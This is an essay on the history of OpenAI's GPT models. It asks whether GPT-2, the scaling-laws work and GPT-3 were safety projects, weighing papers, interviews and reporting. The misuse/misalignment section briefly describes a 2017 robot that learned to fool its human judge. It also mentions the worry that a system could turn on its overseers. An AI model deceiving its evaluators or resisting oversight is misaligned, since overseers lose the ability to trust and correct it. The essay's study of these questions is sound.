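OpenAI had already given a general reason for such work in its Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted that week in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI wrote that to deal with AGI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. It similarly argued in *Mission*, an undated web page from when it had 60 full-time staff, that working on fundamental advances in capabilities would put it at the forefront and so give it influence.

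The argument assumes that somebody will build AGI, and that the people who build it will have more influence over the outcome than people who only comment on it. A group that cares about safety should therefore stay near the front of the field, which means making AI more capable. By this reasoning, a language model can serve safety even if nothing about the model itself is safe, as long as it keeps OpenAI ahead.

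This is probably the best case for calling GPT a safety project. But like the argument from OpenAI's mission, it isn't specific to GPT, and its assumption about influence may be wrong. An organisation that stays at the frontier also spurs its rivals to catch up. OpenAI was aware of the danger, since its Charter warns of a competitive race without time for precautions. Its remedy was a promise to give way to a safety-conscious rival close to AGI, typically one with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI itself would have judged whether a rival qualified, and the promise didn't limit what it built before then. The promise may also have lapsed, since the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 leave it out, according to a blog post, *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026).

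### The GPT-2 paper and the GPT-2 announcement

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which begins by describing what the model could do. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. To get pages of reasonable quality, the researchers used links that Reddit users had shared and others had voted up.

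OpenAI tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning it for any task. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 was still well behind specialised systems at answering questions, summarising and translating, but OpenAI expected more computing power and data to help. OpenAI also published samples of the model's writing, which it said it had picked by hand. About half of GPT-2's attempts at writing on familiar topics were reasonable.

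The rest of the announcement is largely about policy. OpenAI listed useful applications, such as writing assistants and better speech recognition. It also warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and mass-produce spam and phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Because of these risks, OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version of GPT-2. It quoted its Charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would one day lead it to publish less, and suggested that GPT-2 might be the beginning of that change.

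OpenAI released a technical paper, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", alongside the announcement. Its six authors were Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever. The announcement's author list omits Child and Luan and adds Daniela Amodei and two people who worked on policy, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. A year later, OpenAI researchers treated the GPT-2 paper as an early and rather weak attempt to get a model to do a task from instructions or examples in its input, with 4% of answers correct on one set of questions.

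OpenAI had partly different groups of people write up GPT-2's scientific purpose and its public safety message. In the safety message, OpenAI explained why it was holding the model back but gave no safety reason for having built it. It also said that controlling this kind of research would require slowing AI progress as a whole. It treated that as a reason why control was impossible, though someone who feared AGI might have thought that slowing progress was a good idea.

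### The staged release

OpenAI at first promised only to discuss its decision again in six months. In May 2019 it adopted a more definite plan it called staged release. It would publish a smaller version, look for signs of harm, and then decide whether to publish the next larger one.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters | Kept back the larger versions, the training data and the training code |
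| May | 345 million | Gave the two larger versions to partners working on AI and security; published samples of the models' output for research |
| August | 762 million, which OpenAI later recounted as 774 million | Published a six-month follow-up |
| November | 1.5 billion | Completed the release |

OpenAI's plan to release the weaker versions first assumed that larger models would be more useful to wrongdoers because they write coherent text more reliably. A spammer who has to throw away most of a model's output saves little work. OpenAI hoped the delay would give other people time to study the models, build tools for detecting machine-written text, and get used to the idea that a fluent article might not have been written by a person. For the May release, it published about 250,000 samples from each model and setting to help researchers working on detection.

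When OpenAI decided to release the 345-million-parameter version in May, it considered how easily people could use each model size, whether anyone was already misusing the models, and how soon others would build their own. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as good as this one. Holding it back would therefore have prevented little harm.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, gives the best account of what OpenAI found about the misuse of language models after it announced GPT-2. OpenAI monitored online forums where people discuss fraud, malware and misinformation. It found much discussion of misuse after the announcement, but fewer experiments and no successful uses. The discussion rose and fell with media coverage, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea. Groups with more skill and money, such as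 those working for governments, don't discuss their plans in public, so OpenAI asked professional threat analysts about them. The analysts saw no change in the operations that might have benefited from language models.

These findings don't show that the staged release worked. Misuse would be rare if the delay had given people time to prepare defences, but also if GPT-2 had never been much use to criminals. The threat analysts' explanation supports the second possibility. They thought language models might not be worth much investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models beat existing ways of producing text and methods of controlling their output were still primitive. The full GPT-2 had also been public for six months by the time the GPT-3 paper appeared.

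### Was the warning publicity?

The announcement started an argument among machine-learning researchers over whether OpenAI's claims were valid, according to a retrospective blog post, *The AI That Was "Too Dangerous"* (2026). Critics suspected that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. In their favour, OpenAI let selected news outlets try the full model when it made the announcement, according to the Wikipedia article *GPT-2*, while withholding it from other researchers. The announcement also ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. Withholding the model also seemed to break OpenAI's word, because it had told the California authorities in a filing that it wanted to "openly share its plans and capabilities" (OpenAI, 2017).

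OpenAI had anticipated part of this criticism. It wrote in the announcement that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the model. It wanted to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for a discussion. It called the decision an experiment, and pointed to similar debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity about when to publish findings that people could misuse. If the purpose was to practise for more dangerous models, withholding GPT-2 made sense even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless. This defence doesn't fully answer the charge of seeking publicity, because an experiment in changing how a field publishes needs publicity to work.

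OpenAI's later actions are easier to judge than its motives. It released successively larger versions, as it had promised, and explained the May release in some detail. In its six-month follow-up, OpenAI noted that Hugging Face had also decided not to release the large version of a conversational model based on GPT-2, and that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had withheld the large versions of a similar model, GROVER. These groups may have been following OpenAI's example more than judging independently. But it is hard to explain all of this as publicity alone, and OpenAI could easily have been both worried about misuse and pleased with the coverage.

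### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment is when the system pursues something its designers and users did not intend. If a fraudster asks a language model for a convincing letter from a bank and the model writes one, that is misuse, because the model did what its user wanted and the user wanted to do harm. OpenAI's grasping robot of 2017 is an example of misalignment. Nobody was trying to do harm with it, but it learned to fool the person judging it because its training had rewarded the wrong thing.

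OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement warned that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", which covers both faulty design and misuse. Almost all the harms listed in the GPT-2 announcement concern how people might use the model. OpenAI also mentioned biased language, which can appear without anyone intending it, but did not discuss a model pursuing goals of its own. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), which summarised an October 2020 meeting about GPT-3, listed the difficulty of aligning a model's objectives with human values under technical limitations, and misuse and disinformation under effects on society.

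Misuse and misalignment need different remedies, and sometimes a remedy for one makes the other worse. Withholding a model can stop a spammer from using it, but does nothing about a model with the wrong goal, because its developer is still running it. Training a model to follow instructions reduces misalignment in the everyday sense, but some of those instructions will come from criminals. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), acknowledges that models which follow users' intentions better are also easier to misuse.

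The staged release of GPT-2 is reasonable evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously in 2019. It provides little evidence about whether OpenAI was worried about misalignment in language models, and even less about why OpenAI trained GPT-2, since a decision about publishing a model comes after the decision to build it. The staged release is therefore weak support for the view that GPT was a safety project, though some people cite it as evidence for that.

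### What the scaling-laws paper measured

In January 2020 a group that included Radford and Dario Amodei published measurements of how much language models improve as they grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. For each one they recorded the loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token. When neither data nor training time was holding the model back, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

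L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a model with 150 million parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.74, which means the model typically assigns a probability of about 6% to the token that comes next. With 1.5 billion parameters, the loss is about 2.30 and the probability is 10%. Similar formulas held for the amount of data and computing power.

| What increases tenfold | Exponent | Fall in the loss |
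|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Computing power, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

Each row assumes that nothing else is in short supply. The returns diminish quickly, and halving the loss by adding parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many. But the trends were steady, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude, and the detailed design of the network mattered little. Changing its proportions by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The researchers also calculated that with ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much data.

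"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledges that it has no theory to explain the trends it reports. It also acknowledges that its formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, so at least one must fail by that size. It puts the uncertainty in that figure at a factor of ten in either direction.

The paper has no passage on safety, alignment or misuse. Kaplan and colleagues did thank Christiano, Clark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress, for discussions and comments on drafts. So people with an interest in AI risk knew about the work and helped with it, but we can't infer from an acknowledgement what they hoped it would achieve.

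A safety team could want this kind of forecast for good reasons. If developers can predict how good a model will be before they train it, they can prepare tests and precautions, and governments can get some warning. OpenAI had already argued publicly for something like this. Measuring and forecasting AI progress was one of the three main topics of *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), which was addressed to a committee of the US Congress.

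The 2020 scaling laws forecast a model's loss, while a safety team mostly needs to know when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide what looked like sudden changes in ability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) support this warning in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, where they point out that as models grow, some skills improve steadily while others level off or get worse. They trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, and its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual kind of formula. It is therefore possible to forecast particular skills, at least on ordinary tests, but this requires more than the 2020 laws.

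Those laws were good at predicting the return on a larger budget, which a company needs to know before it pays for a larger model. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that scaling laws have "substantially guided empirical progress" in large-scale machine learning. Judged by its effect, the scaling-laws paper belongs with capabilities research, even if some of the people who worked on it valued it as a warning.

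### GPT-3

In the GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, Brown and colleagues used the scaling results to explain why they built the model. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, so they thought it plausible that the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the input would grow too. To test this, they trained a model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 and ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

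"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, aimed to remove the need for thousands of labelled examples for every new task, which GPT-1's approach still required. That need limited what people could use language models for. It could also make the models unreliable, because a large model trained on a narrow set of examples may learn accidental patterns in them. People, by contrast, usually need only an instruction or a couple of demonstrations.

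GPT-3 received its instructions and examples as ordinary text, with no further training. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it beat the best earlier model that had been trained specifically for the task and also had to answer from memory. On questions about a conversation, it scored 81.5 without examples, compared with 55 for GPT-2. It still did badly at some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

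Brown and colleagues discussed human feedback in the limitations section of the GPT-3 paper. They expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually stop working. They noted that training treats every token as equally important, and that useful systems such as virtual assistants "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. They suggested learning the objective from people, training with reinforcement learning, and adding images. For the first suggestion, they cited a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues. Ziegler also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper.

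This passage counts against the claim in the 2023 forum thread that OpenAI built text-imitators to avoid building agents. The people who built GPT-3 thought useful software might be better modelled as pursuing goals, and they presented this as a direction for research, without any warning. The passage also bears on later statements by people involved that OpenAI scaled up GPT in order to apply RLHF to it. The paper shows that they had human feedback in mind by May 2020, but this passage treats it as a way to get past the limits of prediction, on a par with adding pictures. Someone who wanted better language models in order to practise human oversight would have presented the models as the means and oversight as the aim, though perhaps not in a paper for this readership.

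Brown and colleagues gave most of their discussion of broader impacts to misuse and bias. They called it "a concerning milestone" that readers had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones, and listed phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes as possible misuses. They also found that for 83% of the 388 occupations they tested, GPT-3 was more likely to follow the occupation with a male word than a female one. Unlike misuse, this bias can occur without anyone intending it. It comes from accurately predicting text that people wrote with those biases, so it illustrates how predicting text can differ from doing what people want. The InstructGPT paper later described next-word prediction as "only a proxy" for what people want from these models.

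They also thought that criminals would become more interested in language models once researchers had made them consistent and easy to steer. Much of what RLHF does is make models easier to steer. By their reasoning, the method OpenAI later presented as alignment was therefore likely to increase the risk of misuse, which had been OpenAI's main public worry since GPT-2.

### Paid access

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send text to the model and get text back while the model stays on OpenAI's computers. This gives the company some control over misuse. It can restrict what customers do with the model, watch for abuse, cut off offenders and limit how much text anyone generates, all of which the InstructGPT paper lists as advantages. OpenAI could do none of this with a model that was free to download. It also had a practical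 reason to use an API. Brown and colleagues had written that models of this size were expensive and inconvenient to run, and few customers could have run one themselves.

GPT-3 also gave OpenAI something to sell. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for nine months, it had no language model on the market, so fear of misuse was a fairly natural explanation, though critics thought the company wanted publicity. With GPT-3, preventing misuse and earning money were both reasons to keep the model private, so the decision to do so is poor evidence of which mattered more.

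## What the researchers have said about their own motives

OpenAI's papers and release decisions don't settle why particular people did the work. Two of those people, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, have explained their motives at length. Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he left to run Anthropic. Both men are known for their concern about AI risk, and much of the testimony about their colleagues comes from them.

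### Christiano's account of his work on RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano traces the work to a view he already held in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and to train the system towards highly rated actions. He preferred this to trying to write down human values as a formula. But he expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps to fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for them to respond.

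One possible remedy he had in mind was amplification. Another was adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that make a system misbehave and then train it to do better in them. All the remedies needed a system that could learn from expensive human judgements, and researchers who doubted that this was practical weren't interested in the problems that would come afterwards. By his account, he worked on RLHF to make the remedies possible to build and to get other people interested in them. He expected the basic method to be inadequate, so its later failures don't count against his account. Its commercial success doesn't count against it either, because RLHF had to work before anyone could study how it failed.

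Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, the year he finished his doctorate. He first considered synthetic feedback, in which a program answers each question by a fixed rule in place of a person. That would have shown that a system could learn from a manageable number of answers. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him to use real people straight away because the result would be more compelling. A program answers consistently, so success with one would not have shown whether hurried, inconsistent human judgements were good enough. The advice shows that Amodei was interested in RLHF from the start, though a manager who only wanted an impressive result might have given the same advice.

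Christiano then wanted to apply human feedback to language, which he considered the most important area for RLHF and for alignment generally. In mid-2017 Radford helped him build a prototype using LSTMs, a kind of network that reads text in order and is older than the transformer, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and to have an early version of amplification running on language models around the end of that year. He later thought both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Counting from mid-2017, that factor moves the language version to between late 2018 and the end of 2019, which fits the publication of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues in September 2019.

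The prototype shows that Radford knew, a year before GPT-1, that a safety researcher wanted a better language model, but it doesn't show that he built GPT-1 for that reason. He had already called for larger models in his April study of product reviews, for reasons unrelated to human feedback.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017. According to Christiano, Irving wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, and was even more convinced that this work should be done on language models. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for running and scaling language models, because the work on GPT-2 was happening in parallel. So researchers with safety motives were doing engineering that could have helped anyone who wanted larger models, whatever their purpose.

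When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. It refined RLHF in its work on summaries until the method seemed ready for use in products. Some members began applying it to products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others worked on simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to help with parts of the job, which was closer to Christiano's original aim. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind, took over. In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT, Filan (2021) introduced Christiano on a podcast as having run OpenAI's "language model alignment team".

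Christiano wrote his history while under criticism, but his 2015 posts, the introduction to the 2017 paper and the 2018 work on amplification all set out the same aims. He also admitted things that hurt his case. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working in an interesting way on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He therefore saw some merit in the argument that safety researchers could have left RLHF for others to develop and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. His word is the main evidence for the failed prototype and Amodei's advice, but he gains little from either claim.

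### Amodei's claim that human feedback was the reason for scaling

Amodei has tied the growth of the GPT models to this work much more closely than Christiano did. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among its founders that Anthropic published in December 2024, one founder recalled that language models had excited the group because they would have to learn much of what people leave unsaid. At the time, the founder said, people imagined AI becoming very powerful without understanding human values or even being able to communicate with us. Amodei broke in to mention human feedback, "which was the whole reason for scaling these models up". He said the earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of".

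Chris Olah, a founder known for studying the inner workings of neural networks, then gave another reason. He said the scaling work was part of the safety team that Amodei had started at OpenAI, whose members thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and the problem of safety seriously. Someone answered "Correct," which would mean more if it came from Amodei. A machine-made transcript of Anthropic's recording confirms the words "the whole reason" but attributes "Correct" to the founder who had opened the conversation. Its speaker labels aren't reliable enough to settle who said it, since they use the same letter for Olah and for someone asking how a paper that Olah had worked on came about.

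Amodei gave a fuller version in July 2025 to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who was preparing Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*. According to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he called GPT-2 and GPT-3 "an outgrowth" of alignment work. He said that he and his colleagues had tried RLHF on small language models, including GPT-1, and it hadn't worked, so they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 to study it on larger ones. RLHF was itself meant to lead to what he called scalable supervision, also known as scalable oversight.

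He had said something similar in 2019, when he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on". This short remark is better evidence than the longer explanations, because he made it before GPT-3 came out, years before ChatGPT, and before he had Anthropic to defend. It shows that he didn't invent the connection with human feedback afterwards. But it describes only one use he had in mind, and he could have had others.

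By 2024 Amodei had more at stake in the answer. On his website, he says he led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF, though others give Christiano more of the credit for RLHF. If he enlarged the models for the sake of RLHF, then the work of his that most advanced capabilities was also safety work. The same history also supports Anthropic's strategy of training powerful models, which the company argues safety research needs.

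### The other reasons he has given

In 2023 Amodei explained the same decisions differently. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he came to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017. The belief began at the Chinese company Baidu, where his job was to build the best speech-recognition system he could. He tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it more data, and he saw very consistent patterns. He later saw the same patterns in robotics and in systems that played the video game Dota.

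Language attracted him because predicting text draws on many abilities. To continue "two plus two equals", a model has to know some arithmetic. To continue a story in which Chuck takes away something that Mary left in a room, it has to keep track of what Mary knows. GPT-1 convinced him because the same model could do many other tasks with a little fine-tuning, and he saw that it could be made much larger. He did not mention human feedback as a reason for making it larger.

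In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei discussed GPT-2's attempts to translate an English sentence into French after seeing five examples in its input. The translations were terrible, but he took them as the beginning of something without a limit. Asked what was most different about GPT-3, he cited its size and its ability to write simple Python programs, even though Python made up only about 0.1% to 1% of the text OpenAI had collected. Human feedback came up later in the conversation, as a way to steer a model's values.

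Both interviewers were asking about scaling, which probably shaped his answers. Elsewhere in the interview with Patel, Amodei did argue that safety research needs strong models. He said weak models had held back attempts at debate because they couldn't argue coherently enough for a person to judge. This closely resembles the argument about RLHF, but he used it to explain why Anthropic should work with the most advanced models, not why he had wanted to enlarge GPT-1.

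He was making that argument before ChatGPT existed. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from March 2022, he compared large models to a computing cluster, as infrastructure for safety research. He also wanted to study abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. He said a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70% or 80% of the time. He said future systems might change just as abruptly in more dangerous ways. Studying such jumps is a reasonable motive for training large models in 2021 or 2022, but it explains GPT-3 less well, because OpenAI learned about them largely by building GPT-3.

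### Do Christiano and Amodei contradict each other?

Christiano denied that GPT and RLHF both began as alignment strategies, whereas Amodei says alignment work was the original reason for building GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the contradiction disappears when GPT-1 is treated separately. In his 2025 account, Amodei said "other people at OpenAI" had built GPT-1, and he didn't claim they had alignment in mind. His claim is about the later decision to make the model bigger. Radford could have developed pre-training as ordinary language research, and Amodei could then have wanted to scale it up for alignment work.

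Christiano and Amodei were also talking about different plans. Christiano rejected the story that OpenAI had built models to imitate text because this would be safer than reinforcement learning. Amodei wanted larger text models so that he could use reinforcement learning on them. These plans are nearly opposite, so Christiano could consistently deny the first while accepting the second. He also accepted that people with safety motives had helped to train language models.

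Some smaller differences remain between Christiano's and Amodei's accounts. Christiano remembers the RLHF project as running in parallel with GPT-2, with its own infrastructure to build, which suggests that OpenAI didn't make GPT-2 mainly for that project. But the two projects were closely linked. Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Amodei co-wrote both the GPT-2 paper and the 2019 paper on human feedback, which used a version of GPT-2. Christiano's history also mentions the failed attempt with LSTMs but no failure with GPT-1. There was time for one, since Irving was building his team the year GPT-1 appeared. Amodei may well be right that it happened, but the claim depends on his memory.

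### Was it "the whole reason"?

Amodei and Olah have both given other reasons, so the phrase can't be literally true. Amodei used it in passing in a friendly conversation and may have meant only that RLHF was the reason that mattered most to him. Whether that weaker claim is true depends partly on which model he meant.

A safety motive is most plausible for GPT-2. The LSTM prototype had disappointed Christiano, and GPT-1 was apparently too weak as well, but the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was good enough for the 2019 experiments on style. Anyone who wanted to use human feedback on language had good reason to want a model of about that size.

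The case is harder to make for GPT-3, which was more than 200 times as large. When OpenAI was developing it, the published RLHF results on summaries were still poor, and a researcher could reasonably have blamed the model. But in 2020 OpenAI got good summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so RLHF needed far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion. Scalable oversight is a better explanation, since debate and amplification require a much more capable model than summarising does. Yet Christiano expected those methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. The full size makes more sense as a test of whether the scaling trends would continue, which is close to the reason Brown and colleagues gave in the GPT-3 paper.

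Olah's forecasting reason fits the scaling-laws paper better than any single GPT model. It could also explain part of the interest in GPT-3, because a forecaster would want to see whether the paper's trends held for a much larger model. But a chart that leads officials to take AI safety seriously can also lead investors and rival laboratories to spend more on AI. Olah's stated aim doesn't conflict with the desire for more powerful systems, and the work could serve both.

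| Statement | When made | Speaker's interest | Support from documents of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano wanted RLHF as a step towards better oversight | January 2023 | Was defending himself against critics | Strong: his posts from 2015, the 2017 paper and the 2018 work on amplification |
| Amodei wanted a language model that people could give feedback on | 2019 | Led research at OpenAI, but had no product based on RLHF to defend | Strong: the 2019 paper describes such a model |
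| Human feedback was "the whole reason" for scaling | December 2024 | Runs a company that sells large models and stresses safety | Partial: the GPT-3 paper mentions human feedback, but as one future direction among several |
| The safety team worked on scaling in order to forecast AI trends | December 2024 | Co-founded the same company | Partial: OpenAI argued publicly for forecasting in 2018, but the scaling-laws paper gives no safety reason |
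| Amodei expected larger models to keep improving | 2023 | Was raising money to train larger models | Strong: the GPT-2 announcement, the scaling-laws paper and the GPT-3 paper |

The last statement gives the best-supported reason for GPT-3, and that reason isn't about safety. It doesn't rule out a safety motive, though, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful has more reason to worry about it. Amodei himself resists separating safety from scaling. In 2023 he described them as two snakes coiled around each other, and in 2025 he said it was very hard to work on one and not the other. If he is right, wanting bigger models and wanting safer ones may have felt to him like a single motive. But then we can infer little about why he scaled the models from the connection with safety, because it would exist for anyone who scaled them, including someone who cared only about profit. He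 added that a developer does most to improve the field through decisions made by the whole organisation, such as when to release a model. By that standard, training GPT-3 did not in itself contribute to safety.

### Colleagues with other motives

The record is less consistent for the other people who shaped the work. Documents from the time support a safety motive for Irving and Leike. Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal "AI safety via debate", and Leike signed DeepMind's 2017 announcement, which presented RLHF as technical safety research.

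Radford's early papers explain the work in terms of performance. In his interview with Patel, Amodei describes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI founder and co-author of the GPT-2 paper, as an early believer in scaling. Shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever told him that "the models, they just want to learn", which Amodei took to mean that they would improve if developers removed the obstacles. The remark gives a reason to expect larger models to work, but it is not evidence of whether Sutskever was worried about them.

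John Schulman's motives are in dispute, but Christiano describes him as a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and who would have done so without RLHF. Christiano talked to people at OpenAI before he began his own work on RLHF, and came away thinking it was not remotely plausible that nobody would use reinforcement learning on language models. Christiano is the person most closely identified with RLHF as a safety project, and his account suggests that others might have developed something like it for their own reasons.

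Amodei likewise described his group as unusual in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), saying its members believed more strongly than most people at the company that models would keep improving with more computing power and that the models also needed alignment. In the 2025 interview with Kantrowitz, he explained why he had started a company by saying that earlier employers had used a story about doing good to recruit staff, and that he had come to think the story was insincere. Kantrowitz took him to mean OpenAI. Amodei also confirmed that his team had about half of OpenAI's computing power for a time while it was scaling up GPT-3. Even if his motives were sincere, they don't explain why the company's leaders gave him that much computing power.

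## What reporting and court evidence show about OpenAI's decisions

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao explains why the company's leaders backed Amodei's plans for larger models. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early donor, has since made public emails, texts and sworn testimony from the leaders themselves.

### Hao's account of GPT-2 and GPT-3

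Hao writes that GPT-1 drew little attention but worked well enough for Radford to get more computing power. Amodei wanted a stronger language model for his safety team's work on human feedback, so he and Radford began working together. Radford collected a larger and more varied set of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained progressively larger models, up to GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters.

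This supports Amodei's claim that alignment work played a part in GPT-2. But in Hao's account, Radford already had his own project, and the next step was to scale it up whether or not a safety team joined.

GPT-2 then changed minds at OpenAI, where many had doubted that language was a promising route to AGI. Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest route to AGI, though probably not sufficient alone. Meanwhile, the robotics team was spending a lot of money on a mechanical hand that kept having hardware problems. So by 2019, Amodei had a reason to scale language models to advance capabilities, in addition to his interest in human feedback.

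OpenAI also needed money. Microsoft's executives were ready to invest, but Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, was unconvinced. He wasn't excited by OpenAI's success at the video game Dota 2 or by its robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. He wanted a model that could absorb books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions. Some OpenAI researchers thought they might at least make him neutral if they trained a larger language model on tasks closer to what he wanted. In April 2019 a small group flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2. According to Hao, this persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

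OpenAI used the first step beyond GPT-2 to win over an investor while it was withholding the full GPT-2 from the public as a precaution. The two decisions are compatible, because a supervised demonstration doesn't let anyone use the model to write spam. But the demonstration shows that language models had commercial value to OpenAI a year before it sold access to one.

Amodei wanted the next model to be far larger. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with ten thousand Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training neural networks, and he proposed using them all at once to train a single model. Researchers at the time considered a model large if it had been trained on a few dozen chips. Many of his colleagues doubted the plan would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable.

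Other reports confirm the hardware. The technology news site GeekWire reports that Microsoft and OpenAI built their first supercomputer within six months of announcing their deal in July 2019, and that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it. A passage from The New Yorker, reproduced by ArtsJournal, gives the same figure of ten thousand chips. Neither report says who proposed using all the chips together.

Hao reports that the leaders who supported the plan each had a different reason. Amodei wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over other developers. Sutskever wanted to test his belief that transformers would keep improving with scale. Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available. Only Amodei's reason had to do with safety, and even he had others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he recalled writing a document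 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" when GPT-1 had just come out. The document argued for scale in general, and he said it was not about language models in particular.

Four people approved GPT-3 for different reasons, and we can't tell from Hao's account which of those reasons were necessary for the plan to go ahead. Amodei may have sincerely wanted GPT-3 for safety, but that doesn't mean OpenAI trained it for safety, since his colleagues could have supported the plan without sharing his aim.

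### The lead-time argument

OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model could be more dangerous. Hao writes that Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the obvious one, and that Altman agreed with him. OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible, but not release it immediately. The Charter had argued that OpenAI needed to be at the frontier to have influence. Amodei's version adds a claim about time, and it depends on three premises:

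1. Other organisations will soon build such models whatever OpenAI does.
2. If OpenAI builds them first, it will have some time before the others catch up.
3. OpenAI will use that time to make the models safe.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If nobody else was about to build large language models, OpenAI was creating the danger it wanted to guard against. If rivals learned what to build from its models, going faster would shorten its lead. And if OpenAI used its lead to sell products, the lead would do little for safety.

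The belief that others would build AI anyway predates OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages.

Other companies did later build large language models, which seems to prove him right, but Hao disagrees. She reports that Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, urged his division to pool its computers and train one giant model, and that Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. DeepMind moved sooner, putting more resources into language models after GPT-3. But Irving, who had joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, had brought a memo arguing for language models and scale and circulated it there. Hao concludes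 that no other company put unqualified sums into scaling before ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's particular mix of founders, ideology and fundraising made the difference.

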